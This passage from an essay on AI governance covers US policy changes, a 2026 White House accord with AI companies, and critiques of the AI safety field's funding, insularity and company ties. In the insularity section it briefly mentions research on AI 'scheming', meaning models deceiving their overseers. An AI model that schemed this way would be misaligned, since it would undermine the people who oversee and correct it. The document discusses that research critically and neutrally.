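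The change in the United States was more awkward for outside researchers. In 2024, GovAI dealt with the US government mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. GovAI joined the institute's consortium and answered three formal requests for advice. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had prompted much of the institute's early work. That year, GovAI's researchers turned to subjects closer to the new administration's interests, such as promoting exports and the cost of building data centres. This kept them useful in Washington, but it also meant that the administration was influencing their research.

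By September 2026 the White House preferred voluntary agreements to new rules. President Trump rejected AI guardrails early that month, but on September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

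All the signatories of the 2026 accord except xAI had also made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023. Nvidia made its commitments in September, two months after the others. An order requiring developers to report on their largest models followed in October, so the commitments could look like a first step towards regulation. That order had been revoked by the time of the 2026 accord.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton understands the purpose of audits from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he could sue companies for misleading their investors. The accord gives nobody a similar power to sue companies that break it.

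## Objections to the field's money, framing and membership

In 2017 Ryan Calo worried that talk of superintelligence would distract policymakers from harms AI was already causing. At the time, the people who feared superintelligence had little money and few contacts in government, so their priorities had little influence. By the end of 2023 they were briefing senators and helping to staff a British institute, and critics were asking who funded them, who they were and who benefited from their work.

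### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Roytburg and Miller call this kind of worry the "distraction argument". Money, talent and public attention are limited, so resources devoted to preventing a catastrophe that may never come can't help people whom AI is hurting today. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Congress seems to give a technology "one shot" before turning its attention elsewhere. If Congress uses that shot on rogue AI, borrowers whom a bank's software wrongly rejects may wait years for a law.

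Timnit Gebru, who founded a research institute after she left Google, and Émile P. Torres made a broader accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that this tradition's discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argued that the AGI movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, because people can develop safety protocols for those.

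This history is a reason to check whose welfare the field overlooks, and Nick Bostrom's 1996 email gave critics another reason. But the history has no bearing on whether a language model can help a terrorist make a pathogen. The accusation also fits companies that are building AGI better than it fits researchers who want to stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes from the tradition that Gebru and Torres attack, yet in 2025 it proposed a treaty banning research that could lead to superintelligence. The two sides nearly agree that nobody should be building such a system now.

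But they have rarely worked together. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, Campos and Schiff recount, some prominent ethics researchers criticised him for not reacting when Gebru lost her job there. Gebru had wanted to launch a "Slow AI" movement in 2022, but the next year she and others severely criticised the calls for a pause because they emphasised extinction.

Part of the dispute is over the word "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which asks for independent audits and protection from discrimination, with California's SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. Hiring software that rejects qualified women could easily meet SB 1047's standard while failing the Blueprint's. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a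 woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) points out that many people applauded Harris for raising current harms, but that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI".

There are some signs that safety research is displacing work on current harms. In 2023, Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute ruled out work on bias in 2025. But companies cut staff for many reasons, and the British government was shifting its focus more towards security than extinction risk.

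Other evidence suggests instead that research on AI ethics and AI safety both had plenty of room to grow without displacing each other. President Biden's 2023 order covered civil rights and jobs as well as biological threats, and Campos and Schiff write that government documents on AI overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics. In Roytburg and Miller's sample of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, the 2,959 pure ethics papers slightly outnumbered the 2,874 pure safety papers. The combined yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, yet the sample made up only 6% of what the conferences published. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, similarly drew just 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI.

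The evidence doesn't support the claim that work on present harms shrank overall. That work may well have declined in particular institutions, or grown more slowly than it would have without the extinction warnings of 2023, though nobody can test the second possibility. Publication counts also don't measure how senators spend their time, which was Venkatasubramanian's concern.

### Donors and their advisers

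Politico's October 2023 report was mainly about money. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had given three senators leading roles on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

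Critics objected most to the conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only seemed independent.

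In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND a large grant, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who was not a fellow, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document wasn't final and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and the other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

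Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that anyone was acting for financial gain, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or pursue particular policies. In a 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it didn't expect them to hold any particular worldview.

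Some of the coverage exaggerated. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, but Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* was a public call for applicants, and Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Not every fellow was writing AI bills; one of the three senators' offices said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

Open Philanthropy's other defence is that its grantees disagree with it and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen cite the two conflicting studies of biological risk and an essay contest in which they gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking. These disagreements are real, but the biology studies differed on how dangerous current models were, not on whether the danger deserved study. A large grant to someone who thought discrimination was the main problem would be better evidence. In Politico's *DC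 vs. Silicon Valley*, one critic called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

The grant record is much stronger evidence that donors set the agenda than that they bought conclusions. Donors funded people interested in particular risks, and some of those people worked in offices that were writing bills. Politico didn't trace a clause of any bill to a fellow, and licensing, the policy that most alarmed the critics, never passed. Full disclosure, as Skaggs proposed, would take little effort and remove some of the suspicion.

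### Is the field closed to outsiders?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson also called AI safety a "near-monoculture". They argued that its mostly technical agenda couldn't address the critical questions, and that researchers had to study AI together with the people and institutions that use it. Campos and Schiff attribute the monoculture partly to the rationalists, a community that formed around the writings of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the website LessWrong.

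Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied how this culture sustains itself. According to Princeton CITP, they looked at four of its activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. She notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what governments think about AI. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had become one epistemic community.

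Their evidence shows how someone could go from a student group to an influential job without meeting many serious critics, but not how many people do. People who post on forums and enter prize competitions are also the easiest to study. A researcher who came to AI from arms control might not appear in any of the four places. In the forum discussion *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, one researcher disputed the monoculture charge, saying they had started before reading *Superintelligence* and had never liked MIRI's approach.

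Ahmed has since been harsher. The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarises her view that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and that much of the field is rooted in American hostility to China. Some of the field's members have used fear of China to argue for speed or for controls, but Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warned in 2018 against exaggerating China's strength.

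The best examples of insularity come from technical research. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports three reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at ordinary machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy. It also describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" by AI to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when confirmation bias and insularity damaged the research. The paper treats scheming as a serious danger and calls for better evidence of it.

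People in this culture still disagree about a great deal, including whether OpenAI and Anthropic have made the world safer. Campos and Schiff describe one group that wants to use advanced language models to automate safety research, and another that thinks this could backfire and wants development to stop. Their shared way of arguing evidently doesn't lead them to the same conclusions, though it may limit which conclusions they consider.

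Roytburg and Miller's network study gives a rough idea of how separate the safety and ethics camps are. Their headline figure, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, makes the separation look greater than it would to a typical member. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, their results imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share that stays within a camp is therefore

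(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83%.

But a collaboration between the camps involves both of them, so 277 of the 377 collaborations that involve a safety researcher, or 73.5%, stay within the safety camp. For ethics researchers, the figure is 214 of 314, or 68.2%.

Those links depend on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected of 4,564 authors, the overall figure rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. They also found that 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the camps. They suspect that ethics researchers stay away because of the distraction argument, and that many engineers do so because they can't turn a call for justice into a change to a model.

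*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety papers on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers all came from two conferences and many of the safety papers from selected labs, so the method probably exaggerates the differences, which makes the overlap more convincing. There have been attempts to build on this overlap. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes two days of talks between the camps in November 2023, which Lazar helped organise.

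The charge of insularity is better supported than the charge of monoculture. By the network study's measure, ethics researchers are nearly as insular as safety researchers.

### Who is in the field

Critics disagree about which disciplines are missing. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI had a background in technical AI research. Lazar and Nelson complained that the field's agenda was too technical. Both criticisms can be right, because a philosopher with no experience of building AI can still treat a political problem as a mathematical one.

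Transformer calls the community small and homogeneous, and Campos and Schiff call it elite, but neither gives figures for gender or nationality. The evidence on geography is better. Transformer describes a high concentration in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the institutions whose papers they added to their safety collection. The list includes GovAI, RAND, FHI and Tsinghua University in Beijing, but no institution in India, Africa or Latin America. They chose the institutions from references in earlier work, which could easily miss places that Western researchers rarely cite. The list also doesn't show where an institution's staff grew up.

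People in the missing countries have an interest in the results. The certification scheme that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed could cause an uncertified country to lose its export markets, and the American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia and Brazil. AI companies also depend on poorly paid workers with insecure jobs, many of them in the Global South. Gebru's institute studies these workers, according to TIME. A research agenda written by them would probably start with wages and contracts, which Allan Dafoe's agenda hardly mentions. These are good reasons to widen the field's membership, but they don't show that the existing proposals are wrong.

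A narrow membership also limits what the field can achieve. Campos and Schiff compare the field with the animal welfare movement, where Henry Spira had very little money but won changes from large companies. He threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with bad publicity while staying in regular contact with their employees. AI governance researchers have excellent contacts inside companies but little public support, so they have had much less leverage.

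### Too close to the companies, or in their way?

Campos and Schiff also object to those contacts, which they compare to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. They think such ties may discourage funders from supporting anything too hostile to the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so the policy would entrench them.

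Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies that have vast resources and give smaller ones an advantage. Who is right depends on whom the law covers. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.4% of it on compliance, and one with $10 million spends 20%. Raji is right if the law covers both companies. If it exempts the smaller one, as most of California's SB 53 does, Levine is right, provided that the smaller company can compete without growing large enough to be covered.

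The companies also disagreed about licensing. A month after Sam Altman asked Congress for it, Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed the idea because it "looks like picking winners".

The field also supplies AI companies with staff. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* contains an exchange in which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours defended listing jobs at AI companies, saying that working for one, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. People who take that advice may make a company more careful, but they also help it build its products and make it look responsible.

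They may also find it hard to publish criticism. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about how a paper would come across. Another former researcher said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Transformer names neither person, but their accounts are consistent with Miles Brundage's complaint that OpenAI had restricted publication too much.

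There is good evidence that these ties affect what company researchers publish, but much weaker evidence that they determine what the whole field recommends. This is because people in the field have proposed licences, audits and an international ban, and Meta refused to sign a European code that GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped write.

The opposite charge is that the field obstructs AI companies. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that AI's growing economic importance had led to "a new and well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts". The strongest case for it is that safety rules delay useful products, discourage open models and help China catch up, all to prevent disasters that may never happen. Opponents of SB 1047 made the argument about open models, and supporters of an AI race make the one about China.

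SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code give this charge little support, since none of them requires a licence or bans open models. Chip controls have had a larger effect. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to support them. The controls cost American companies sales, so Nvidia has a better claim to have been obstructed than any AI developer, though security officials had their own reasons for wanting them.
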